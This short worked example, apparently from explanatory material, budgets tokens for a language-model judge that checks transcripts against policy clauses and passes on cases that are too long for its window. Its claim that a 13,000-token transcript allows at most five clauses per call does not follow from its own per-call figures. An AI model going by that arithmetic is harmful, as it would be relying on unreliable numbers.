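Suppose programs handle 20 of the policy's 60 clauses, and the judge has the 16,384-token window. For an 8,000-token transcript, the judge can cover the other 40 clauses in four calls of ten clauses each, using 10,384 input tokens per call. A 13,000-token transcript leaves room for at most five clauses per call, which brings the input to 14,384 tokens. A 20,000-token transcript doesn't fit even with a single clause, so the software withholds the verdict and passes the case on.
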